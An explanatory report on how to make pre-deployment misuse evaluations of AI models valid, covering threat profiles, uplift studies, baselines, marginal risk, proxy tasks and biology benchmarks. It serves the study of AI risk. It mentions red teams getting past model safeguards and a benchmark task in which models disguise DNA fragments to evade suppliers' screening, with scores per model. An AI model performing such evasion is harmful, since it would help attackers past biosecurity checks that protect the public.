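# Measuring the misuse risk of AI models before deployment: what makes an evaluation valid

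## What a misuse evaluation is for, and what makes it valid

A misuse evaluation tests how much an AI model could help someone deliberately cause harm, such as by breaking into computer networks or making a biological or chemical weapon. The companies that build the most capable models run these tests before they release a new one, and government institutes in the United States and Britain also run them. The results influence whether a company releases the model, who gets access to it, and what protections come with it. Misuse evaluations don't cover accidents or harm that a model might do without a malicious person directing it.

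Evaluators cannot safely test misuse directly, because that would mean, for example, giving a model to a terrorist group or building a weapon in a laboratory. So they give the model a substitute task and use its score to infer the real-world risk. The evaluation is useful only if that inference is justified, which is usually harder to establish than the score.

### What misuse risk depends on

*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), draft guidelines from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines misuse risk as the risk that someone will deliberately misuse an AI model to cause harm. Dual-use foundation models are large general-purpose models that perform well, or that someone could easily modify to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public safety. Risk here combines the probability of the harm and its size, which is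 close to a definition that safety engineers already use. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points to ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide for safety standards, which defines risk by the probability and severity of harm to people.

A test of a model measures neither quantity directly, because both depend on who wants to do harm, what money, time and skill they have, and what stands in their way. NIST notes that serious harm usually takes a chain of tasks, and that a model may help with only a few. Someone planning a biological attack, for example, still needs materials, equipment and a way to spread the agent. Controls on those materials may affect the risk more than anything the model can do.

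In computer crime, too, the risk from a model can rise or fall after its release even if the model doesn't change. *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a report from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes a widespread attack in February 2026 by a low-skilled attacker who used several commercial AI services. The attacker reportedly used credentials stolen in earlier incidents to get into devices that had weak passwords and no multi-factor authentication (a second check at login). If the owners had turned on the second check, the same attacker using the same AI services would probably have got into fewer devices.

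Would-be attackers already have search engines, textbooks, ordinary software and older AI models. A developer deciding whether to release a new model therefore mainly needs to know its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond what people could already do. Measuring that requires a baseline for comparison, such as internet search alone or an already deployed model whose risk is known. This report calls such a model a reference model (NIST's term is "proxy model").

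### Capability, uplift and safeguards

Evaluators ask three different things about a model, and people who read the results often run them together.

A capability test measures whether the model can do all or part of a task relevant to the harm. Evaluators try to get the model's best performance because an attacker would too. In this process, called elicitation, they adjust the prompts, train the model further, or put it in a scaffold, which is software that lets it use tools, keep notes and work through many steps. Evaluators may also use a helpful-only model, a version that the developer has trained not to refuse, because refusals would hide what the model can do.

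An uplift study tests whether people do better with the model than without it. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines harmful capability uplift as the marginal increase in a user's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools already allow. It proposes expressing this as a ratio, the performance of people with the model divided by the performance of people without it. If novices complete 10% of a task with a search engine and 25% when they also have the model, the ratio is 2.5. A rise from 1% to 2.5% gives the same ratio, so a report should give both raw figures as well.

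Safeguard tests are run on the product that customers will use. Safeguards are measures that hinder misuse, such as refusals, account checks, monitoring, and classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers). A red team, a group that plays the attacker, tries to get harmful help from the model despite these measures. Vaccaro and colleagues complain that these exercises tend to stop as soon as harmful content appears. Such an exercise shows that the safeguard failed, but not whether anyone could have used the content or found it with a web search.

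None of these results can substitute for the others. A model may answer expert questions very well but give novices little uplift, because they do not know what to ask or cannot carry out the answer in the lab. A model that fails at a whole task alone can still help a person past the one step they could not do. NIST observes that for many tasks there is no simple way to split the work between human and machine, and only a test of the two together gives a directly meaningful result. If a model is weak, it may matter very little that a red team can easily bypass its safeguards.

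### From a threat to a decision

Whichever of these an evaluator tests, the reasoning has the same series of links: a threat profile, a task, an environment, elicitation, a score, a claim about the world, and a decision. The threat profile describes who might misuse the model, what malicious task they would attempt, how they would use the model in it, and how harm would follow. The task, environment, and elicitation turn that profile into a test, and the remaining links connect the test's result to a decision.

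Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new model would let a criminal with little skill break into the networks of small firms. Evaluators give the model 40 "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the solver exploits a flaw planted in a practice system to find hidden text. The model solves 12, and the evaluators correctly calculate its score as 30%.

The threat profile itself may be wrong. The people most likely to use the model this way may belong to an organised gang with skilled members, who would get much more out of it than a beginner. NIST gives the similar example of automated searching for software flaws, which a criminal organisation and a state might use differently, so each needs its own profile. Ziosi and colleagues judge that the frameworks available to developers for anticipating misuse are immature, and find that most organisations do not systematically list the ways someone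 could misuse their systems.

An evaluation can test a skill that the crime doesn't depend on. If unskilled intruders mostly get in with stolen passwords, as in the case from February 2026, then skill at finding planted software flaws is largely irrelevant, and the developer would learn roughly as little from a score of 80% as from a score of 5%.

A practice system that nobody monitors can overstate what a model could do against a real firm, which may have alarms and staff who shut intruders out. Elicitation often understates the model's ability. Evaluators who allow one attempt at each puzzle and supply no scaffold might see a model solve 30% of the puzzles, when it would solve 60% for a patient criminal with ordinary tools. Nobody knows the size of either error, so evaluators can't assume that the two cancel out.

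The 30% score is exact for these 40 puzzles but only an estimate of the model's success rate on puzzles of this kind. If the 40 are a random sample, 12 successes give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 18% to 45%. Some of the solutions may also have been on the web when the developer gathered its training data, in which case part of the 30% score comes from memorization. NIST advises evaluators to avoid such overlap between test and training data and to measure any that remains.

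A developer needs more than the model's 30% score to claim that it substantially raises the risk of break-ins at small firms, or that it doesn't. If a free model that anyone can already download solves 11 of the same 40 puzzles, compared with this model's 12, the test gives almost no evidence of added risk.

The release decision can be wrong even when the claim is right. For example, the evaluators may have tested a helpful-only model, while the public will get a product with refusals and monitoring. Or the developer may plan to publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, after which users can try to remove the safeguards. The same 30% might justify releasing the product but count heavily against publishing the weights. A careful developer also leaves a margin of safety between the risk measured in tests and the risk it will accept, because attackers will keep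 learning after release.

A weak link between a test and the real task matters less when evaluators know which way it biases the result. Suppose they choose puzzles that experts agree are much easier than a real break-in, give the model good tools and many attempts, and still see it fail nearly all of them. Because every difference from a real break-in favoured the model, its failure is decent evidence that it could not carry out a real one. This is a rule-out test, and NIST recommends starting with cheap tests of this kind and moving to more expensive, precise ones if the result is unclear or worrying. The approach works only as long as the model fails, because passing an easy test leaves open whether it could do the harder task.

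### Validity and reliability

Social scientists have names for most of the faults in the example, and people who evaluate AI have borrowed them.

A test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is claimed to measure. The puzzles lack it if the model solves them by recalling published solutions. Vaccaro and colleagues describe more broadly how scores on safety benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) often rise simply because models become more capable in general, which lets a company present an ordinary gain in ability as progress on safety.

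A comparison has internal validity if the measured difference was caused by what the researchers varied. Suppose volunteers with access to a model break into more practice systems than volunteers without it, but the first group also included more programmers. The researchers cannot tell how much of the difference is uplift from the model and how much is due to programming experience. The standard remedy is to assign people to groups at random, though chance can still leave the groups unequal in a small study.

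External validity is whether a result holds outside the test, in the conditions that the threat profile describes. It is especially hard to establish for misuse because evaluators cannot ethically or legally test in those conditions. They have to use proxy tasks, which are safe or simpler substitutes for the dangerous task, and Vaccaro and colleagues regard the resulting doubts about external validity as unavoidable. Results can overstate the risk as well as understate it. NIST warns that a cheap benchmark may suggest a dangerous capability that more rigorous and realistic testing fails to confirm.

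A test is reliable if it gives about the same result when repeated with another run of the model, another grader or another batch of similar questions. Reliability is different from validity, because a test can give consistent results that are wrong, like a bathroom scale that always reads three kilos too heavy.

In practice, evaluators often give up some realism to make a test easier to repeat, or the reverse. A multiple-choice test is easy to repeat a thousand times but doesn't resemble a real crime. A trial in which novices work in a real laboratory is much more realistic, but it takes months and may have few participants, who differ widely in ability. Neither design is better in every respect, and a developer can learn more from both kinds of result than from either alone. The methods are also new. NIST has drafted separate guidance on automated benchmarks, and its announcement, *Towards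 Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, says that consistent practices to support validity and reproducibility "are only beginning to emerge".

### The NIST draft and its Appendix C

The draft on misuse risk, NIST AI 800-1, is a set of voluntary guidelines from the US AI Safety Institute, then a new body within NIST. The institute published a first version in July 2024, received comments from more than 70 experts, and released the second public draft on 15 January 2025, with comments open until 15 March. According to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, the revision put more weight on marginal risk and added three appendices, on evaluation methods, chemical and biological misuse, and cyber misuse.

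They set seven objectives, from identifying possible misuse before training to disclosing how the developer manages it. Objective 4 covers measurement and has two parts: evaluating the model's capabilities on tasks relevant to misuse, and red-teaming the safeguards. Uplift studies belong to the first part, as one way of measuring capability.

Appendix C supports that first part with a table of five characteristics on which measurement tasks differ. The measurement environment is the setting in which the model works, which may be a list of questions, a computer system, a conversation with a person, a physical laboratory or a simulation. The grading procedure is how evaluators decide whether the model succeeded. They may use a known right answer, a rubric that an expert or another AI system applies, or a measurable effect such as software that passes its tests. Model involvement is whether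 the model does the task alone or assists a person. The conclusion drawn may be absolute, about what the model could do in the world, or only relative, about how it compares with another model or with people. The relationship to the misuse scenario is how closely the task resembles the real misuse, and the draft distinguishes five degrees, from a close match to a task that is merely simpler.

The table describes kinds of test without ranking them, and the draft presents it as incomplete and likely to change. It has no row for the threat profile or for elicitation, which the draft covers in its main text. The table works well as a checklist for reading someone else's evaluation, since a report that doesn't state one of the five usually has a gap in its argument.

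No final version had appeared by early December 2026, when NIST still listed only the second public draft. The institute behind it has changed its name twice. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it in June 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and by November 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The newer name fits a presidential order of September 2026. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that the order directs federal agencies to replace "AI" with "SI", for superintelligence. The center's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. On 8 November, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press story, reported that the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing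 its research.

Sixteen days later, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced the first public draft of SP 2400-801, which is devoted to uplift alone. The draft is open for comment until 22 February 2027.

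## Specifying the threat: who, doing what, compared with what

Evaluators need to know whose misuse they are testing for before they can recruit participants, set a budget or decide what counts as success. The threat profile defines this in four parts: the task, the actor, the way of using the model and the mechanism of harm.

### What each part of the profile decides

The attacker's task determines what evaluators ask the model to do. NIST advises developers to list every task in the chain leading to the harm and judge how much the model could help with each. For cyberattacks, it suggests looking for bottlenecks, the steps that currently limit how many attacks a group can carry out or how often they succeed.

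The actor determines who takes part in the test and what resources they have. How the actor uses the model determines whether evaluators test it alone or together with a person. The mechanism of harm determines the standard for success. An attacker who can try thousands of inputs against a badly protected website needs a model that is right only occasionally. The same attacker may get only one attempt against a closely watched network, so evaluators would have to measure how reliably the model succeeds rather than whether it ever does.

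Engineers can't write a threat profile from technical knowledge alone. In its comments on the second NIST draft, the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a US civil liberties group, said developers should consult independent experts, including social scientists, when they create these profiles. It argued that information about how hostile actors are likely to behave matters as much as information about the model. But it conceded that an accurate profile may depend on sensitive information that a company can't safely share with outsiders. The government holds much of that information for chemical and biological weapons, and NIST suggests that federal agencies give developers suitable profiles to test against.

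Profiles also take time and money to write. Schuett, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Comments on the Initial Public Draft of NIST AI 800-1*, proposed that developers of less capable models could write fewer and less detailed ones. They would expect the fullest effort for models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, which they call a good but imperfect proxy for capability. The second draft has a similar rule for chemical and biological misuse, under which developers mainly need detailed profiles when a model may extend what malicious actors can already do. That rule is closer to the real concern but harder to apply, because a developer has to know roughly how capable the model is before deciding how thoroughly to assess its capabilities.

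### How attackers differ

For chemical and biological misuse, NIST separates states from non-state actors and gives three examples of non-state actors: an organised violent group with some funding, an individual with a doctorate or equivalent experience, and a lone actor or small group with little expertise. These examples differ in scientific skill, time, access to materials and ability to use AI models. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) proposes a fuller scheme that also covers cyberattacks. Evaluators describe an attacker using six attributes: skill with AI, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Each attribute has four or five levels, and evaluators choose a level or range of levels for each.

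Participants should have about the same prior knowledge as the imagined user. Undergraduates standing in for a trained microbiologist, for example, may fail at steps the microbiologist could do without help. For tests of the model alone, Zhang suggests giving it the results of the steps the imagined user could do unaided, so that the score reflects only the steps where AI would make a difference.

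The attacker's budget limits how much computing the model can use and how many attempts it can make. If a model finds a particular software flaw on 2% of independent attempts, it has about a 10% chance of finding the flaw at least once in five attempts, and about an 87% chance in a hundred. Which figure to report depends on how many attempts the attacker can pay for and whether he can tell a correct answer from a wrong one.

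Evaluators should also match the length of the test to the time the attacker has. Someone with six months can learn from failed attempts, while participants with one afternoon may spend much of it getting used to the software. For an organised group, Zhang recommends several sessions in which participants divide the work. The equipment in the test also represents what the attacker could obtain, so evaluators who provide a university laboratory are assuming that the attacker has access to one.

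The last dimension is access to the model. A test of the public product, with its safeguards, is the wrong test for attackers who have downloaded or stolen the weights.

These differences affect how much a model helps and how to express that help. In their review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) argue that lone actors mainly gain information and troubleshooting help but still struggle with the physical work, while organised groups can pool their skills and turn the same information into action. States may gain less in relative terms because they are already highly capable, yet even a small improvement could matter more for them. For example, raising a state team's chance of success from 80% to 84% multiplies it by only 1.05, while raising a novice's from 1% to 3% triples it, but the state team gains more percentage points. Chan and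 colleagues therefore want evaluators to report uplift separately for each group of users.

Zhang's scheme deliberately covers only what attackers can do, not what they want or how many there are. NIST tells developers to consider both of these omitted factors, since they affect the probability of harm. *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) points out that attackers' skills, resources and intentions are hard to find out.

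### One skill, two tests

NIST gives finding software flaws as an example of a skill that needs separate profiles for criminals and states. The skill also needs two different tests, and the table shows what these might look like. The criminal group follows one of Zhang's examples, and the state team combines NIST's description of state hackers with the highest levels of money and time in Zhang's scheme.

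| | Small criminal group | State team |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Five people who build software around AI models but have only basic security knowledge | Dozens of security specialists with their own tools |
| Task | Find common flaws in the websites of many small firms | Find an unknown flaw in a widely used operating system or firewall |
| Route to harm | Break in, lock the firms' files and demand payment | Spy on a power company for months, or sabotage it |
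| Time | A day to a week | Six months or more |
| Money | $50,000 to $1 million | More than $10 million |
| Access to the model | The public product, or weights that anyone can download | Weights on the state's own computers, with further training on private data |
| Who takes the test | Teams of programmers without security training, over several days | Professional flaw-finders with the model, and the model alone in a scaffold that experts have built |
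| Success | Number of websites in which the team finds a usable flaw | One confirmed flaw that an intruder could exploit reliably |
| Baseline | Similar teams with ordinary scanning software and existing free models | Similar specialists with their usual tools and the best model they already have |

Suppose a new model finds most of the common website flaws but none in the operating system, and specialists work no faster with it. The first test would show a large uplift and the second none. Another model might make hundreds of suggestions about the operating system, of which three are good. A specialist who can pick out those three saves weeks of work, but the criminals can't tell them from the rest. A single score for "finding software flaws" would not show which group each model helps.

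The second test is also much harder to run. Few evaluators can hire dozens of specialists for six months, so they would probably time human experts on smaller problems and extrapolate. Extrapolating makes the result less certain, and this is the test that covers the attacker who could do more damage.

### How developers describe attackers

Companies' published safety policies rarely give this much detail. Zhang collected the descriptions of attackers in twelve developers' policies as of April 2026, covering cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. One of the most specific came from Magic, which described a malicious actor with the ability of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months, and $1 million to spend on computing. Other developers referred to "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" actors without defining those terms. Cohere, Naver and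 Nvidia described no attacker in either area. Some major developers of downloadable models, including DeepSeek, had published almost nothing of the kind, even though nobody can recall such a model once it is released.

Zhang surveyed general policies, not individual evaluations, so the survey can't show that the test designers had no particular attacker in mind. But companies promise realistic testing in several of these policies, and a test can only be realistic with respect to some attacker. If two companies have different attackers in mind and don't say so, their uplift figures may look comparable when each is, in Zhang's words, "a delta against a different zero".

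Zhang wants developers to describe the attackers they are concerned about on all six attributes in their safety policies, and to explain in each new model's report how the tests matched those descriptions. An outside body would check this and keep a public register. The idea comes from medicine and economics, where researchers write down their plans before they see the results so they can't quietly change the question to fit them.

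Zhang bases some of the levels on data. The money levels draw partly on a study of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000. The time levels draw on how long American terrorists spent planning and how long computer intruders stayed in a network before anyone noticed them. As Zhang acknowledges, those are different phases of an attack, so the time levels do not mean quite the same thing in the two fields.

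Evaluators also may not apply the levels consistently. Zhang says the criminal group in the example has "intermediate" skill with AI and rents its infrastructure, but assigns it the levels for advanced skill and for infrastructure that the group itself controls. Zhang did not test whether two evaluators would give the same attacker the same levels. Even a rough scheme would be useful, though, because readers would notice if a developer had left an attribute blank.

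### Amazon's definition of a non-expert

Amazon has been more explicit than most about who counts as a non-expert. Its safety policy concerns help to "a non-subject matter expert", and *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) sets out criteria that define such a person by a minimum and a maximum level of education. Amazon used these criteria in a trial in which non-experts wrote attack plans and experts graded them.

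For the chemical part, the minimum was one college-level course in chemistry or a related subject. Participants could be studying for a degree in the field but could not have completed one, and equivalent experience from work or a hobby also counted towards this maximum. The biological criteria were similar, but only courses in areas such as microbiology, cell biology or genetics met the minimum, so a course in nutrition or ecology did not. The radiological minimum was a course that covered radiation. The nuclear part had no minimum, because its scenario concerned smuggling, and an introductory physics course does little to prepare someone for that. Its maximum was two courses in nuclear science.

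Gupta and colleagues exclude people below the minimum because such people could not act on a model's instructions and would still face obstacles at every later stage. They give two reasons for the maximum. The first is that experts can already plan attacks, so including them would inflate the measured effect of the model. This is not very convincing for a controlled trial, because both groups would include equally expert people. The second reason is better. The safety policies are mostly about whether a model gives a dangerous ability to people who would otherwise lack it.

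The maximum still leaves out people who may matter. Chan and colleagues suggest that users with basic university training may benefit more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Some of these people meet Amazon's criteria, but a recent chemistry graduate doesn't meet the chemical ones. The criteria fit only one of NIST's three examples of non-state attackers, the lone actor or small group with little expertise. If Amazon finds no uplift for its participants, it can't conclude that there is none for the other two kinds of attacker.

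The framework also requires a study to cover several stages of making and using a weapon, such as acquiring resources, production, delivery and avoiding the authorities, in scenarios that aim at 100 or more casualties. A model therefore doesn't count as dangerous merely because it helps with one easy step, and the results don't apply to smaller attacks. The nuclear scenario was narrower. It ended with moving stolen material across a border, so it did not include an attack.

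Each participant played a character with a fixed budget. Three of the four scenarios had a lone attacker with $7,500, consistent with Zhang's evidence on what terrorist plots cost. In the fourth, a nuclear smuggler had $75,000. Gupta and colleagues state these figures, so a reader who thinks the real danger comes from a richer group can see that the trial did not cover it.

### Choosing a baseline

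Even for one attacker and one task, a model's apparent danger depends heavily on what it is compared with. Suppose novices complete 40% of a set of tasks with a new model, 36% with an older free model and 15% with internet search alone, while experts working without AI complete 60%. The new model's uplift is 25 percentage points over search but only 4 over the older model, and novices using it still score 20 points below the experts.

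The first comparison shows what AI adds to search, and the second shows what this release adds for people who already use AI. The comparison with experts matters most for attackers who can't hire any, because a model that performs as well as an expert would give them expertise they lack. A state that already employs such experts might only work faster.

Amazon's baseline is publicly available research and tools, and trial participants without the model had a traditional search engine. But free AI models are also publicly available, so the trial may have overstated what the new model would add for an attacker who already uses one. According to Gupta and colleagues, Meta's safety framework includes existing AI in the baseline, along with textbooks and the internet.

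NIST's cyber appendix shows how a developer might estimate marginal risk from a capability. A model can let attackers make more attempts, succeed more often, or attempt attacks that were previously beyond them. Suppose it automates a task that takes 20% of the time in each operation. A group that needed 100 hours per attack now needs 80, so it can make 100/80 = 1.25 times as many attacks. If each attack does the same damage, the marginal risk is 25% of the damage that such attacks cause without the model. NIST warns that the real effect may be smaller, since the additional targets may be harder to break into, or larger, since cheaper attacks may attract more criminals. For rare disasters, NIST suggests multiplying the size of the harm by the increase in its probability.

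### Marginal and cumulative risk

The argument for marginal risk is that it measures what a release decision can change. If attackers can already download an equally capable model, withholding a new one does little to stop them and deprives everyone else of its benefits. Marginal risk also excludes any risk from information that people could already find elsewhere, such as in a library.

Several groups urged NIST to rely on marginal risk. Jung (2024), in *Comments of TechFreedom*, a submission from a US technology policy think tank, noted that another federal agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, had weighed marginal risks and benefits when it assessed open-source models. Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) wanted NIST to reconsider its deployment advice with a focus on marginal risk. Abbate and Lekas, writing for the Software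 & Information Industry Association, suggested that a marginal risk framework could help separate the risks of widely open models from those of more controlled ones. The guidelines in the second draft apply to marginal risk.

When a new model is compared with existing models, each release can raise the baseline for the next. For example, novices might complete 10% of a dangerous task with search alone, and five successive models might raise this to 14%, 18%, 22%, 26% and 30%. A developer that adds safeguards only when a model improves on existing models by at least 5 points would never add any, though novices would now complete three times as much of the task. Many trials would be too small even to detect a 4-point difference.

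How a developer estimates the baseline can hide the same trend. NIST suggests starting from the damage that a type of cyberattack currently causes. If a developer updates that figure every year, the baseline will come to include damage that earlier models helped to cause.

A defender of marginal risk can reply that withholding the sixth model would not undo the effect of the first five. This reply is right if anyone can download the earlier models, because their developers can't take them back. It is weaker if the baseline consists of models that companies run on their own computers, since the companies could still restrict them. It is weakest when the developer set the baseline itself with its previous release. And if each company treats its competitors' models as fixed, all of them can justify a series of small increases in risk that none would have accepted all at once.

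The cumulative total can also mislead. Over the same years, firms may have fixed the flaws that the early models were good at finding, so a higher score on an old task doesn't necessarily mean more harm.

A developer can deal with much of the problem by using two baselines. One is whatever attackers would have if the new model stayed unreleased, which is the right comparison for deciding whether to release it. The other stays fixed, such as search without AI or a particular old model, and shows the cumulative change across the whole series of models. The fixed baseline will become harder to maintain, because many search engines now show AI-written answers and few participants have never used a chatbot. Keeping the old models, tasks and results now would help developers who want a fixed baseline in a few years.

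## How closely the test task matches the misuse

Once evaluators have a threat profile, they must choose tasks for the model to attempt. Appendix C of the NIST draft distinguishes five relationships between a test task and the misuse. Each requires a different assumption to draw a conclusion about the threat from the test result.

### The five relationships

In a close match, the model attempts the same kind of task as an attacker would. NIST gives the example of an authorised attempt to break into a real computer system. If the model gets in, attackers could probably use it against similar systems, and if it keeps failing, attackers using it would probably fail too. Both conclusions assume that the system is typical of the ones attackers would choose. A bank that volunteers for such a test may have much better defences than the small firms a criminal gang would target, so the model's failure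 there would be weak evidence that those firms are safe.

A safe proxy is a harmless task that demands the same skills as the dangerous one. For biological weapons, evaluators might test whether a model can help someone make a harmless agent with similar properties to a dangerous one. If the two versions are equally difficult, the result is strong evidence of whether the person could do the technical work for the dangerous version. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, argue that a laboratory trial may overstate the danger if the harmless version is too easy or the equipment too good, and understate it if real attackers would have more time and stronger motivation than the volunteers. NIST suggests asking scientific and national security experts to check how well the proxy matches the real task,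 writing down the assumptions, and using several comparable tasks.

Evaluators can also test a subtask, a single step of the misuse. According to NIST, weak performance on one step can strongly indicate that a model will do badly at the whole task. This assumes that attackers need the step and have no other way past it. Strong performance shows only that the model makes that step easier. How much that matters depends on the step, because a model that helps with something everyone can already do adds very little. NIST gives the example of laboratory steps that novices find particularly hard.

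Evaluators sometimes use test tasks that are outside the misuse but that experts think require similar capabilities. For example, they might study how much a model helps scientists with harmless work in ordinary biology laboratories. Whether or not the model helps, the result shifts the estimate of risk by an amount that depends on how similar the skills are, and experts may disagree about that. When the tasks distantly resemble the misuse, NIST accepts such evidence only where a large error would be tolerable, such as in setting a cautious upper limit on what a model can do.

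Tasks of this kind work better for comparing models. If a new model is worse than a reference model at solving laboratory problems, it is probably also worse at related misuse. But NIST's example of this reasoning is faulty. In it, laboratory studies have found that an older model gives "sufficient uplift" for making a virus, and a developer concludes that a new model's risk is manageable because the new model scores significantly lower. A model can score lower than a dangerous one and still be dangerous. The comparison would be reassuring only if the older model had given little uplift. NIST's draft may have meant "insufficient".

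In the last relationship, experts are confident that the test task is much simpler than the misuse, even if the two are only loosely related. For instance, finding security flaws in a few lines of code is much easier than finding them in a large program. Such a task can serve as a rule-out test, which is informative only if the model fails. Ruling out the misuse this way assumes that the test task is also easier for the model, but experts usually judge difficulty by what people find hard. The order may be different for models, since a model might misread a diagram that any student could follow and still know more virology than a specialist.

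### Why failure can show more than success

A low score on a step that an attack requires sets a useful upper limit on the danger, because the attack can't succeed more often than the step does. If attackers using a model complete the step 2% of the time, they complete the whole attack at most 2% of the time, however good the model is at everything else. If they complete the step 95% of the time, the attack's success rate could be anything from zero to 95%, so a high score sets almost no limit.

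A model's success at one step of an attack is more informative when evaluators know whether the people in the threat profile can already do the other steps, though evaluators rarely know this. If those people can do every step except one, and the model enables them to do that one, they can probably carry out the attack.

The 2% limit applies to attackers using every means they have. Most tests measure something narrower, such as whether the model can do the step alone in one particular way, so a model's failure on such a test can give false reassurance.

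Attackers may have another route, such as using stolen credentials, as the intruder of February 2026 reportedly did. A similar problem affects part of LAB-Bench, a set of multiple-choice questions about laboratory biology. Its designers put artificial errors into published laboratory instructions and asked models to find them. Ho and Berg point out that an attacker could look up the correct version. A model's failure to find the error is weak evidence of safety, because attackers don't need that skill.

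A test in which a model works alone may understate what it can do with a person's help. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could write programs for a laboratory robot that joins pieces of DNA. In a real laboratory, using a harmless commercial kit, a human assistant ran the programs that OpenAI's o4-mini-high wrote and sent it any error messages, but did not correct the programs. The model used the messages to fix its mistakes, and all three experiments worked, a higher success rate than in simulation. Liu and colleagues suspect that the model had not always checked its own work in the simulation, although it had the software to do so. An attacker with no programming skill could give a model the same feedback by copying and pasting error messages.

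Finally, the model may have refused the task, which sets no limit on what it could do for someone who got past its safeguards.

### The arithmetic of a chain

In the simplest calculation, the chance of completing an attack is the product of the chances of completing each required step. Suppose an attack has three steps, and a group without the model has success rates of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. Its chance of completing the attack is:

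0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.06

If a model raises the second success rate from 0.4 to 0.8, the chance doubles:

0.5 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.12

Now suppose the third step is much harder, with a success rate of only 0.01. The same help with the second step again doubles the overall chance, from 0.002 to 0.004. But if 1,000 such groups tried, the model would add 60 successful attacks in the first case and only 2 in the second. A test of the second step alone would give the same result in both cases. When the third step is this hard, even a model that guaranteed success at the first two steps would leave a group with a 1% chance, so evaluators would do better to test whether it helps with the third.

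This calculation assumes that the steps are independent, so that success at one doesn't change the chance of success at the next. Real attackers differ in skill, and a group that is good at one step is often good at the others. Suppose half the groups are skilled and succeed at the three steps with rates of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, while the other half have rates of 0.1, 0 and 0. The averages are still 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. But the skilled groups complete the attack 43% of the time and the others never do, so the overall rate is about 22%, not the 6% found by multiplying the averages.

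Multiplying the success rates of the separate steps can also overstate the chance of completing them all, because later steps depend on earlier ones. A group might finish the first step with a poor-quality result that looks like a success but ruins the third. Evaluators will miss this if they give every participant in a test of the third step good starting materials.

Evaluators can avoid the assumption by following the same people through every step and measuring the success rate at each step only among those who completed the previous ones. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) traces one laboratory task this way. Of 77 participants with AI help, 60 got past the first stage, 33 past the second, 29 past the third and 12 past the last. The success rates for the four stages are 78%, 55%, 88% and 41%, and their product is 16%, the share of participants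 who finished.

The three-step calculation also assumes only one attempt at each step. If a group can try the third step three times, with an independent 30% chance each time, it has about a 66% chance of succeeding at least once. That raises its chance of completing the attack from 6% to about 13%. A second route to the same harm would raise the overall risk further.

### What biology benchmarks measure

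Developers have relied heavily on automatically graded question sets to assess biological risk. Ho and Berg reviewed the published evaluations of eight AI companies in June 2025 and found that such sets made up around 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

The three most common question sets were LAB-Bench, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark and the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). WMDP has multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, and Ho and Berg thought many of them were like science quiz questions. They thought the VCT was much more informative about real risk because it deals with practical problems that arise in virology laboratories. Its questions often depend on tacit knowledge, the know-how that scientists rarely write down, and its designers tried to choose questions that nobody could answer by searching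 the web.

The VCT is hard even for specialists. Virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own areas of expertise. The test has 279 questions, 172 of which require images, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a new AI model, gives an expert score of 21.1% on the other 107. Liu and colleagues note that models had already outperformed experts on the test in earlier research. But the expert baseline is so low that a model could answer only 40% of the questions correctly and still score almost twice as high as a typical virologist. A novice who relied on such a model would often get bad advice without knowing which advice was bad.

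The VCT is mainly what NIST calls a test of similar capabilities. It excludes explicitly hazardous material, so the *Beam Model Technical Report* treats it as a measure of knowledge relevant to risk rather than of the ability to carry out biological misuse from start to finish.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has a private set of questions on which biologists with doctorates or equivalent experience scored 38%. According to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, the best models exceeded this baseline by up to 60%, which would be a score of about 61%.

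Newer benchmarks test whether models can carry out tasks, not just answer questions about them. ABC-Bench (June 2026), built by Liu and colleagues, mainly at the biosecurity group SecureBio, has three tasks. The model must design DNA fragments that a laboratory could order and join, disguise fragments so that suppliers' safety screening doesn't recognise them, and program a laboratory robot. Each task corresponds to a step someone might take to obtain a hazardous DNA sequence, so in NIST's terms they are subtasks. Liu and colleagues tested eight models ten times on each task and compared them with biologists who had at least two years of programming experience and a doctorate or equivalent experience. The table shows average scores for the experts and four of the models.

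| | Designing fragments | Evading screening | Programming the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 33% | 22% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94% | 78% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91% | Refused every time | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100%, but refused 58% of attempts | Refused every time | 90% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 75% | 44% | 73% |

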